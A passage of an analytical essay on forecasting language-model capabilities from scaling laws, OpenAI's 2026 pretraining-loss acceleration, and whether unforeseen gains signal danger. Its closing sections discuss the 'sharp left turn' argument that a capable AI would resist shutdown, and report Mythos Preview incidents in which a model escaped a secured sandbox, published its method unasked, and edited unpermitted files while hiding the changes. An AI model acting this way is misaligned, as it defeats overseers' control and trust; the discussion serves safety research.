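In a comparison of the two methods, the direct curve was off by an average of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding, where a small error in the predicted loss grows when the second formula turns it into a score, as it did in the worked example.

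These results conflict with the 39 percent less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than five points above guessing, so they were predicting abilities that had already appeared. They also used one training method and extrapolated less than sevenfold. They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above some level of compute, which differs by task, and that the curves hold only for a given mix of training text. When they trained only on general web text from C4, models scored no better than chance on maths and programming. A developer has good reason to be surprised by a ten-point miss if it stays within these limits, but not if it is forecasting an ability its small models lack.

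### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A sevenfold extrapolation is short compared with OpenAI's thousandfold one. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far scores on written answers can usefully be extrapolated. They used saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They held out the result of the largest run and predicted it from runs that used less compute, using 128 problems each from the maths tests GSM8K and MATH.

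On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became useful only when the lower-compute models they were based on included some with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even then, the error was around 10 percent of −ln(pass rate). An error of that size puts the forecast between 47 and 54 percent for a model that solves 50 percent of problems, and between 1.4 and 3.0 percent, a twofold range, for one that solves 2 percent.

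Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. The fitted constants stayed stable even when they were fitted only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This stability is useful for long-range forecasting, though the forecasts were no more accurate overall. A forecaster would also have to predict the large model's probability before using it to forecast the pass rate.

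During a run, a developer can also use the scores of the checkpoints so far. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 public training runs to predict how such scores will continue. It forecasts from the scores in the first 20 percent of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens in a sample of text.

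Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true loss at each later checkpoint. On model families that the methods had not been fitted to, the logistic curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones, and NeuNeu remained the most accurate method. Most of NeuNeu's improvement came from the score history, and the token probabilities added about a tenth. All the tasks were classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to written solutions or code. The error also varied between these tasks, from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ.

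NeuNeu also predicts a range, which a developer needs to identify a gain beyond forecast. Its 80 percent range contained the real score 77.6 percent of the time, so it was slightly too narrow. But if 80 percent of results fall inside a range and the rest split evenly, one in ten will fall above it. A developer that tracked 66 tasks with perfectly calibrated 80 percent ranges would therefore expect six or seven gains beyond forecast at every checkpoint of an ordinary run. Because many tests measure overlapping skills, these gains would often occur together and look like a general leap.

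### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Loss would still be a good guide to ability if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on more than 6,000 checkpoints. Each model's loss on general text was plotted against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and one part of the training was changed at a time.

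Each set of checkpoints followed a smooth curve. Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of the passages barely moved the curve, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, made little difference. But changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will perform similarly on tests.

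They measured performance by the loss on right answers, which still doesn't account for the probability the models gave to wrong ones. The Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC Challenge, although their loss on its right answers fell along the curve as usual. A developer could therefore forecast this loss perfectly and still not know when accuracy would start to rise.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume a stronger version, that models trained on the same text have similar capabilities when their loss is equal. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues for this and check it on a few easy tests with small models of two designs. Accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the hardest abilities of a frontier model. They also note that the rule does not predict what a model will be able to do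 at a loss no model has reached.

Their paper shows that the first step can be unreliable too. They found no reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Even then, separate estimates from models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave similar predictions near the data but very different values for the irreducible loss, which dominates any forecast far beyond the data.

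If the rule holds, a developer can use it to interpret a checkpoint that scores, say, 20 points above forecast. If the checkpoint's loss is well below forecast, the model has learned faster than expected, and the high score may be normal for a model with that loss. If the loss matches the forecast, the developer can look for an older model trained on the same text to the same loss. If the older model scores equally high, the forecaster drew the second curve badly. If it scores much lower on the same test with the same prompts, the new model is different in some way.

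The comparison fails if the developer has changed the training text, as many do late in a run, because the relationship between loss and score changes too. The developer then needs a new forecast from that point.

### Detecting an ability before it appears

All these methods struggle when every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of such models. They fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than ordinary ones, and more examples moved the starting point further towards weaker models. Snell and colleagues described this with two formulas:

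score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays flat at B until the loss falls below E, then rises linearly with slope A. The second formula describes how E changes as D grows, with k, α and C as fitted constants. After fitting both formulas to fine-tuned models, the forecaster reduces D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to succeed.

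"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which each ability would appear on all four tests. For MMLU and GSM8K, the predictions needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, they needed models trained with half. If model size is fixed, a run uses a quarter of that compute a quarter of the way to the point where the ability appears, so the warning could come weeks ahead.

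A forecast that is off by only 0.1 in loss can still be far off about when an ability will appear. In the worked example, the loss falls by that much between 100 units of compute and about 900. Snell and colleagues' errors were often much smaller than 0.1, but their method predicts only when an ability will begin to appear, not how strong it will become. To use the method on a dangerous ability, a developer would also need examples of that ability to train on, and would produce models specialised in doing harm.

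Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had a model try each problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times, and estimated its success rate as successes divided by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 20,000 would both score zero on any normal test, but this method can distinguish them.

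Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best forecast of four was on HumanEval, where they predicted 5.987 percent and the model scored 5.990. For a second series of models, they predicted 4.40 percent and the actual score was 4.28. On a task of naming films from emojis, their prediction was 19 percent too high. They also extrapolated only a short distance. Even though they gave larger models proportionally more text, the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

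Some abilities were hard to forecast even with this method. Of eight tasks that require the model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, five improved faster and faster relative to the fitted curve. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and consider it hard to predict. The other three tasks were too hard for the smallest models to give usable results.

They show that a need for many correct steps can't explain it. If success at each step follows the curve, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the curve predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that the model contains several methods for the same task and that a better one replaces the weaker one as models grow. That would be a real change inside the model, and a curve fitted while the weaker method was in use would not predict it. The evidence is limited, since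 they used 20 questions per task and showed only that a two-method formula fits the scores better. They did not look for the methods inside the models.

### Agent tasks and the RL stage

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a long task, often for hours. None of these studies measures how well anyone can forecast an agent's success, and none tracks a score through an RL run, but the errors in their forecasts can still show how hard the problem is.

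As with the ten-step attack, small errors in forecasting per-step reliability grow over a whole task. The average forecast error in Krajewski and colleagues' tests was two points. If a developer forecasts 97 percent reliability per step and is off by that much in either direction, success on a 20-step task could be anywhere from 36 to 82 percent. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, which makes the outcome less sensitive to any one step, but then the developer has to forecast the repair rate too.

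Mass sampling would help less than it does with short programs. If each attempt took an hour, 100,000 attempts at one task would take more than 11 years of machine time. Scoring intermediate steps, as ExploitBench does, is more practical.

The closest evidence for post-trained models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who estimate a ceiling on scores instead of an average. For each amount of pretraining compute, the ceiling is the score that 98 percent of post-trained models do not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH.

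They then fitted the ceiling to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, which test knowledge and various kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On maths, the ceiling kept rising, so more newer models than expected scored above it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training method would produce this pattern.

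This comparison of old and new models covers only the range where their compute overlapped, so it tests forecasts across time and does not show how high a model with ten times more compute would score. It shows that a forecast based on pretraining compute can go out of date within months when developers improve post-training, and that this affects maths forecasts more than knowledge forecasts.

Forecast errors within a single RL run can be very large. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a forecast that extrapolated from the long flat stretch before the climb would have been almost 100 points too low. A developer might do better by measuring tiny success rates before RL starts. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2 percent, which may be enough for learning to start. Measuring these rates could show which problems are within reach,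 but not at which training step the climb will begin.

### When a missed forecast points to the model

The table compares these records for different kinds of task. It assumes the developer has already ruled out noise, leaked questions and changes in the test.

| What the developer forecast | Record of such forecasts | Likeliest reason for a large miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the same text and training method | Very accurate for GPT-4, from 10,000 times less compute | A change in the model or its training |
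| Multiple-choice scores already well above chance | Misses of 0.5 to 3 points, up to 6.7 times more compute | A change in the model or its training |
| Multiple-choice scores still near chance | Erratic, and sometimes no trend at all | A weak forecast |
| Written maths and short programs that smaller models sometimes solve | Misses of 1.5 to 5.6 points at short range, unreliable beyond about a hundredfold in one test | A change in the model at short range, a weak forecast at long range |
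| Maths scores after post-training | Newer models keep passing the old ceiling | Better training methods that the forecast left out |
| Agent tasks and scores during RL | No measured error rate in these studies, and misses of tens of points are easy to produce | A weak forecast |

In the first two rows, a forecast error several times larger than usual is good evidence that something about the model has changed. The change may be harmless, such as a better mix of science text, but the developer should be able to find it. If nobody can, the error is more informative, because the most common explanations don't account for it.

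A miss in the weaker rows can also come from a real change in the model. But an ordinary model would often produce the same miss, so the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model has really changed. Comparing the checkpoint with an older model of equal loss may help, and so may looking at scores for individual steps.

The abilities that worry safety teams most, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, largely belong in the last row. For a 20-step attack with the reliabilities above, a realistic forecast of the success rate would range from 36 to 82 percent. Few results would exceed a range that wide, and some that should worry the developer would fall within it.

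## A test case: the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining trend

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress. Its models' pretraining loss had fallen slowly for years, then began to fall several times faster in 2026. The record compares successive models from separate training runs, not checkpoints of a single run, so it can't show whether any model improved suddenly during training. But it is the best public example of progress exceeding a trend. Within two weeks, outsiders had proposed several causes for the faster progress.

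### Thirteen base models

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), alongside a proposal for shared limits on AI development. The figures are the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The main values appear in three news reports: 苏's *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (2026), oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The table's last column converts each loss into e^(−loss), the probability that the model typically gave to the right token.

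| Model | Released | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | Below 0.80 | Above 44.9% |
| Unreleased model | – | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, two years later, the loss fell by only another 0.008. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the data in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5.

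METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to these points, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year before February 2026 and 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

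The "seven times" figure is rough, partly because the earlier rate is so small. If that rate were 0.030 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop from seven to five. The ratio also depends on which models are compared. A straight line from GPT-4.5 to the unreleased model, which OpenAI disclosed 21 months later, falls by about 0.08 a year, only half of METR's recent rate. All of these fits still show faster progress.

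Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that ability grew seven times faster. Nobody knows the irreducible loss for this text. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that the closer a model gets to this floor, the more a small fall in loss can mean. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-4.5 would have an avoidable loss of 0.276 and the unreleased model 0.132, less than half as much. If the floor were zero, the same improvement would remove only 16 percent of the avoidable loss.

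### Why the loss began to fall faster

The bend could come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens spreads the same total error over fewer of them, which raises the average even if the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

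Suppose the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens. On GPT-4's scale, o3's loss would then be 0.857 instead of 0.902, and the fall in loss between GPT-4 and o3 would be 0.053 instead of 0.008. Progress in the slow years would look faster, and METR's ratio would shrink. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026.

The test text may also explain the break. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. An unrepresentative sample would be a bigger problem than a small one, because every model predicted the same text and many of its quirks cancel out when the models are compared. If OpenAI's recent training data contain more code like its own, the loss on this snapshot could fall much faster than the loss on other text,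 much as Kim and colleagues' models improved on tests whose vocabulary matched their training data. OpenAI could check this by retesting all 13 models on someone else's code and on ordinary prose.

But a pure artifact would not explain what the newer models can do. According to 杨, OpenAI's researchers saw a model with a loss of about 0.76 solve problem after problem that they had been thinking about for years. 苏 adds that OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those problems. Later reinforcement learning probably contributed to these results, so they don't confirm the size of the fall in loss, but they make it hard to believe that nothing had changed.

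If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is a backlog of research. In a pseudonymous LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once OpenAI solved that problem, it could apply all the delayed research and use its spare computing power at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim to know what happened, but considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

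OpenAI's own statements give this some support. In announcing its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credited "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and later stages. 苏 reports that Pachocki attributes this year's faster fall mainly to long-running research and computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI automation. The loss values also fit, because the first part of the bend only brought GPT-5.5 back to a loss that OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5.

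People worry most about the explanation that AI systems are speeding up AI research, because the resulting systems could speed it up further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes researchers who use coding agents all day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures.

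Timing weakens this explanation for the start of the bend. A model released in early 2026 had already been through months of design and training, so people must have done much of the research behind it in 2025, when the agents were weaker. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the later models, since OpenAI's newest ones have reportedly begun to contribute substantially to research design.

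Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lay on the old scaling law, extra compute would be enough to explain the fall, but if they lay below it, better algorithms or data must have contributed.

Loss alone can't separate these causes. Under the simple scaling law from earlier, with its illustrative exponent of 0.05, going from GPT-4.5's loss to the unreleased model's takes about 36 times as much effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. OpenAI could have reached that loss with 36 times as much training compute, or with six times as much and algorithms that were six times as efficient.

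The backlog is the best-supported explanation so far, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements. If it is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly, because a company can use up a backlog only once, whereas growing help from AI should keep the loss falling fast. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate. The difference matters because Pachocki expects models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to have new abilities that nobody can yet foresee.

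### No matching bend in the benchmarks

If base models began improving several times faster in 2026, their scores on tasks should also have started rising faster. But Techkoll reports that METR sees no break at that point in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own index, the MCI.

A rough check with public scores gives a similar result. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152 in December 2025, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year. Given the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's score alone, the second rate could be anywhere from 12 to 23, which allows for a modest speed-up but not a sevenfold one.

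METR offered a tentative explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than its usual research. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each step uses output tokens. A developer can raise scores by improving the base model's predictions or by training the model to make better use of a long chain of steps. METR suggests that OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 may have come mostly from better use of output tokens, while the loss barely moved, and that in 2026 they may have come mostly from better base models. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so the indices measure the combined effect, which may have risen steadily throughout.

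GPT-6 Astra's token use fits METR's account. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same score of 61 on a general index, but Astra used fewer tokens. On a coding index, Astra scored two points higher with a third of the tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise reports better results with fewer output tokens. A stronger base model may need to write less to reach an answer, but a developer can also train a model to be brief, so token use alone doesn't confirm METR's account. A better test would be to limit old and new models to the same number of tokens. If METR is right, the upward trend in those scores should steepen in 2026.

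Models may also be nearing the maximum scores on the tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks, so neither test can show much further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update, states in the rest of its title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An index made up of such tests could miss a speed-up among the strongest models.

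### The same loss, 22 points apart

The opposite happened in 2024, when OpenAI's models became more capable with almost no change in loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it takes no account of the RL stage. GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, as oaoage reports, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5.

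Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. The rest is hard to divide among causes because OpenAI changed several things within a few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists heavier use of RL, more computing while the model answers, and written reasoning. It found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models showed both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The three measures lean heavily on maths and programming, where software can check the answers that RL rewards. The fourth,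 WeirdML V2, allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

In 2024, benchmark scores bent upward while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat, and in 2026 the loss bent downward while benchmark scores continued as before. A simple measurement error is a less plausible explanation for the 2026 puzzle because the two measures had already diverged once, for reasons that people understand fairly well.

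### Anthropic's loss and benchmark curves

Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's change may look clearer partly because its loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits the backlog explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind would have less to catch up on. It also counts against the idea that OpenAI's bend comes entirely from its choice of test text.

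Anthropic's benchmark scores also began rising faster. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on its version of the ECI had roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes much of the speedup to AI systems doing research, but allows that RL may also have made progress easier.

The shape of the speed-up is uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Anthropic had described the gain as something close to a jump with no change of slope, but METR argues against that in its assessment.

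The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to the AI-assistance explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores began improving roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has had one doubling. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

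The dates partly support this objection. Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster in late 2025, before its loss began falling faster, so better pretraining probably didn't start the speedup. But in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored seven points higher than its predecessor at about the same loss, which suggests that RL was raising Anthropic's scores well before the break. Anthropic may have adopted RL gradually, or something else may have added to its effect. The scores can't show which, because gains from RL look the same as gains from AI-assisted research.

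### What two alarms would have reported

Suppose a safety team had tracked OpenAI's models with two alarms. One goes off if the loss is more than 0.03 below forecast, and the other if the capability score is more than 5 points above forecast. The loss forecasts below extend METR's old rate of 0.022 a year, starting from GPT-4o for the first three models and from o3 for GPT-6. The score forecasts for the first three models start from GPT-4o and rise by 9 points a year, half the later pace. The GPT-6 score forecast starts from GPT-5.2 and rises by 18 points a year, because by then the team would have noticed the faster trend. The comparison mixes Anthropic's version of the capability index with Epoch AI's, but both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

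| Model | Loss: forecast and actual | Score: forecast and actual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.89 and 0.904 | 132 and 142.5 | Score only |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 and 0.876 | 134 and 137 | Neither |
| o3 | 0.88 and 0.902 | 135 and 149 | Score only |
| GPT-6 | 0.87 and below 0.80 | 165 and 166 | Loss only |

The loss alarm does not go off for o1 or o3, two of the largest gains of the period. Their losses were slightly worse than forecast, so a team that watched only loss might have concluded that progress was slowing. The benchmark alarm goes off for both but not for GPT-6. It would have gone off for GPT-6 too if the team had kept the old forecast of 9 points a year, but only because of a change that had happened two years earlier.

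An alarm based on loss would also have gone off late. METR places the bend in February 2026, but GPT-5.5, which came out after that, had a loss of about 0.88, close to the old trend. The team would have had no warning until a later model clearly departed from that trend. METR could date the bend to February only because it had the later models' results.

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest case for monitoring loss. It is the model that reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and a developer can measure loss during pretraining, before the RL stage and the long tests that follow. An alarm on loss could therefore have gone off months before OpenAI's cyber tests, while an alarm on the general index would not have gone off at all. But this is a single model, and OpenAI could not have learned from the loss that the danger lay in hacking, as it did from the cyber tests.

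OpenAI may not have been surprised by GPT-6's loss. Outsiders had drawn the trend it broke using release dates, without knowing how much computing power or which new methods each run had used. OpenAI knew both, and it had predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately from much smaller runs. If it did the same for GPT-6, the result could have matched its own forecast even though it looked like a sharp break to outsiders.

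## Whether an unforeseen gain is evidence of danger

GPT-6's loss may have surprised outsiders but not its developer. But even a gain that surprises the developer is evidence of danger only if the third premise of the argument for halting is true. If a model that beat its forecast is no more likely to be dangerous than one that reached the same score as predicted, the developer can act on the score and ignore the forecast. There are three main arguments that the missed forecast matters.

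### A leap uses up the safety margin

Developers test only at intervals, so they need enough margin between the latest score and the danger threshold that the model won't cross it before the next test. In the earlier example, Run A had a threshold of 60 and normally gained three points per checkpoint, so at 30 points it was ten checkpoints from the threshold. After the jump to 52, it was three checkpoints away at the same rate. If the developer had planned to improve security by the tenth checkpoint, the improvements would now come too late.

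A gradual overshoot has the same effect. A model that starts at 25 and gains five points per checkpoint instead of the forecast three will reach 60 after seven checkpoints instead of twelve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen a similar overshoot in hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The new estimate cut the expected time to prepare for models that could handle tasks four times as long from 16 months to a little over nine.

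An obvious objection is that the margin is 60 minus 52 whether or not the model reached 52 on schedule, and the developer can calculate it without a forecast.

The best reply is that a developer who has only seen steps of about three points can reasonably treat a ten-point step as very unlikely, but this is no longer reasonable after a 22-point step. Another step half that large would take Run A to 63, so Run A is closer to danger than a model that climbed to 52 three points at a time.

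How much closer depends on whether one leap makes another more likely, and the evidence is mixed. The transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied gained in-context learning once and then levelled off. But AISI found that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial network, while a later checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. This uncertainty is a good reason to test more often after a leap.

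A capability jump is most worrying when it exceeds what the test can measure. The longest task in AISI's main cyber test takes a human expert about 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

### Whether unmeasured abilities have moved too

A developer tests a model for only some abilities and makes assumptions about the rest. If the tested abilities are far above forecast, the assumptions about the untested ones may be wrong too.

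Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer who saw unexpectedly high coding scores would therefore have been right to suspect that the model had also become better at hacking.

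But gains can be narrow, as they were with Olmo's maths-heavy training mix. Mythos Preview's gains were uneven too. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model did worse than two predecessors on a test of getting around the screening of DNA orders. The company also judged that the model fell short of the higher biological threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon.

How much one miss implies about another depends on how closely forecast errors on the two abilities are correlated. In the simplest statistical model,

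expected miss on B = r × miss on A

where r is the correlation and each miss is a multiple of that test's usual forecast error. Suppose that a model beats its coding forecast by three times the usual error. If r is 0.9, we should expect it to beat its hacking forecast by 2.7 times the usual error, which is alarming. If r is 0.43, the correlation that Wen and colleagues found between checkpoint scores on two sets of film reviews, the expected miss is only 1.3 times the usual error. A miss on one test is therefore a modest hint. Misses on a dozen unrelated tests are a much better one, because they probably have a common cause.

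If the developer can test for an ability directly, the test gives much better evidence than an unforeseen gain, which soon becomes unnecessary as a hint. The argument for treating the gain as evidence is stronger for abilities that nobody has a good test for, or that would take weeks to test.

### Whether safety training keeps pace

The most worrying argument is that a model's good behaviour may not survive a leap in its abilities. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares treats this as a problem of generalization. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. Soares predicts that its abilities will then carry over to new situations but its alignment will not, and calls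 this the "sharp left turn".

The central analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they kept these drives and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

Soares thinks the same will happen with AI because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers want. A developer might train a system to accept being shut down and see it comply in every test. But a much more capable system would have a reason to resist, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.

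One commenter under Soares's post objects that AI development differs from evolution in many ways, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of those differences. The commenter also questions whether scientific skill and the determined pursuit of goals must arrive together just because they share a deep structure. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet people learned to produce enormous amounts of energy without learning to manufacture matter in bulk.

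Some people argue instead that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. One reason to think so is that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has and how closely people supervise it. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

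Another reply is that there might be some warning before the turn. *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, a post by Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda listed on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page, argues this from a pattern behind many apparent jumps, in which the probability of the right answer rises smoothly long before accuracy does. A developer could track dangerous behaviour in the same way, by recording the probability that successive checkpoints give to a deceptive answer. If that probability fell for months and then began to rise, the developer would have a warning before the model gave such an answer.

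That would work only if someone knew which behaviour to track. The overall loss would help little because a change in a single ability barely affects it. Soares also expects the usual measures of alignment to improve before the turn and create a false sense of security.

Even if Soares is right, the argument gives only limited support to the third premise. The danger Soares describes comes from how capable and general the system is, so a jump that the developer had predicted exactly would be just as dangerous. Surprise adds to the danger only if the developer chose its safeguards and safety tests for the weaker model it expected.

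Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it held a model back from wide internal use for 24 hours of alignment testing. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no coherent misaligned goals and approved the model. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, it edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the file history.

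The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic's automated tests did not imitate long working sessions well, and behaviour this rare shows up only when a very large number of transcripts are examined.

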